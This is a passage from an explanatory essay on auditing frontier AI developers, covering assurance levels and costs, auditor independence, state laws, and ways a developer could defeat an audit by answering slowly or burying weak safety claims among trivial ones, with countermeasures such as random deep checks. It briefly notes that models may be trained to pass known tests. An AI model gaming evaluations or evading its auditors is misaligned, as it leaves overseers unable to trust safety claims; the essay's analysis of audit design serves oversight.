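| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells her |
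| 2. Moderate | Several months | $1 million or more | That the parts she samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving her |
| 3. High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Little beyond the soundness of well-studied security technology |

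Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Audits at these levels can catch mistakes and sloppy work but are unlikely to catch deliberate deception, so a company that hid the reason for its slow answers would probably not be caught. The third level might become possible in early 2027 if enough investment began soon after the proposal appeared in January 2026.

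These costs make the penalties in Illinois look weak. A developer that skipped its first audit could be fined up to $1 million, about what a moderate audit might cost. But skipping another could bring a fine of up to $3 million, and customers might also notice the missing report.

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors but forbids them to make payment depend on the audit's results. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Brundage and colleagues consider a ban on result-based pay insufficient, because an auditor may still go easy on a client that could hire someone else next year. With hourly pay, an auditor no longer loses money on a slow check, but she has more to lose if the client leaves.

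Insurers could pay for audits instead, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. A regulator could also collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. From January 2027, New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its law. This will give it a way to collect such a fee, though the money won't pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular arrangement because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. They also suggest waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a limit on the share of an audit firm's fees that comes from one client. Financial auditing often sets that limit at 10 or 15 percent, but an AI auditor might find this hard to meet because there are so few large developers.

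An auditor with a guaranteed budget of 200 hours has no reason to stop early, but padding still protects most of the developer's claims, because she can check only five at 35 hours each instead of all 20 at 10 hours each. Fixing the number of checks would be better. If the contract required five completed checks, padding would lengthen the audit from 50 hours to 175 without reducing what the auditor learned. A developer that couldn't release its model until she had finished would then lose about three weeks by padding. It might pressure her to hurry, which is another reason for someone other than the developer to pay her.

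**Random deep checks.** The auditor could draw the five claims at random after the developer submits its report. If one of the 20 claims were unsound, she would have a 25 percent chance of checking it thoroughly. With two unsound claims, she would have a 45 percent chance of checking at least one. If an undetected unsound claim were worth $1 million to the developer and a thorough check always exposed it, a penalty of more than $3 million would make a single unsound claim unprofitable on average.

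The developer can't keep its weak claims from being checked by padding them, because the auditor has to finish checking every claim she draws. But it could make them less likely to be drawn by adding trivial claims. If it added 80 to the original 20 and the auditor still drew five, the chance of her checking any given unsound claim would fall from 25 percent to 5 percent. She should therefore draw most of her sample from the claims on which the overall risk rating depends. Anthropic's August report already numbers the steps in its argument about misalignment, which would make such claims easy to identify.

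She can also compare a random sample of public statements with the private evidence behind them. Brundage and colleagues list this kind of comparison among the safeguards against selective disclosure. It would work well for finding omissions like Anthropic's missing estimate.

An auditor who chooses her own tests has to keep them secret, or developers may train their models to pass. Brundage and colleagues suggest planting distinctive text in the test questions, which could later reveal whether a model had trained on them. Secret tests don't always make scores more informative. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI companies, 13 tests and 51 groups of customers. Making the tests private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most tests but moved them further from it on a few. The researchers present these results as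 hypotheses to investigate, because they had to choose many features of the market themselves. Secrecy also makes the auditor harder to check, because outsiders can't examine her questions.

Somebody also has to check the auditors. METR, SecureBio, Transluce and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and rules out payment that depends on results. A shared standard makes it harder for developers to shop around for a less demanding auditor.

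The forum's members write their own rules, so they could make them too lenient. Brundage and colleagues want a stronger body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron accounting scandal. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. There would also need to be enough auditors for it to supervise. Specialised groups probably employ only a few hundred people to evaluate the safety of frontier AI, and if demand for audits grows faster than that workforce, developers may get quick, superficial audits.

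In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei called for federal legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside leading AI companies, and let the government block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

Evaluators inside a company would spend less time waiting for documents, and METR's staff at Anthropic should already be seeing this. The power to block training could change the default on unverified claims, but only if the government used it when a company failed to prove that a risk was low. If officials had to prove that the risk was high, the company would still benefit from every check they couldn't finish.

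The wait could backfire if it ended automatically after 60 days. One evaluator would have about 43 working days, or 344 hours. She could complete 34 checks at 10 hours each, but only nine at 35 hours each, so a company could keep most of its claims from being checked by answering slowly. Lawmakers could prevent this by pausing the 60-day count whenever the company owed her an answer.
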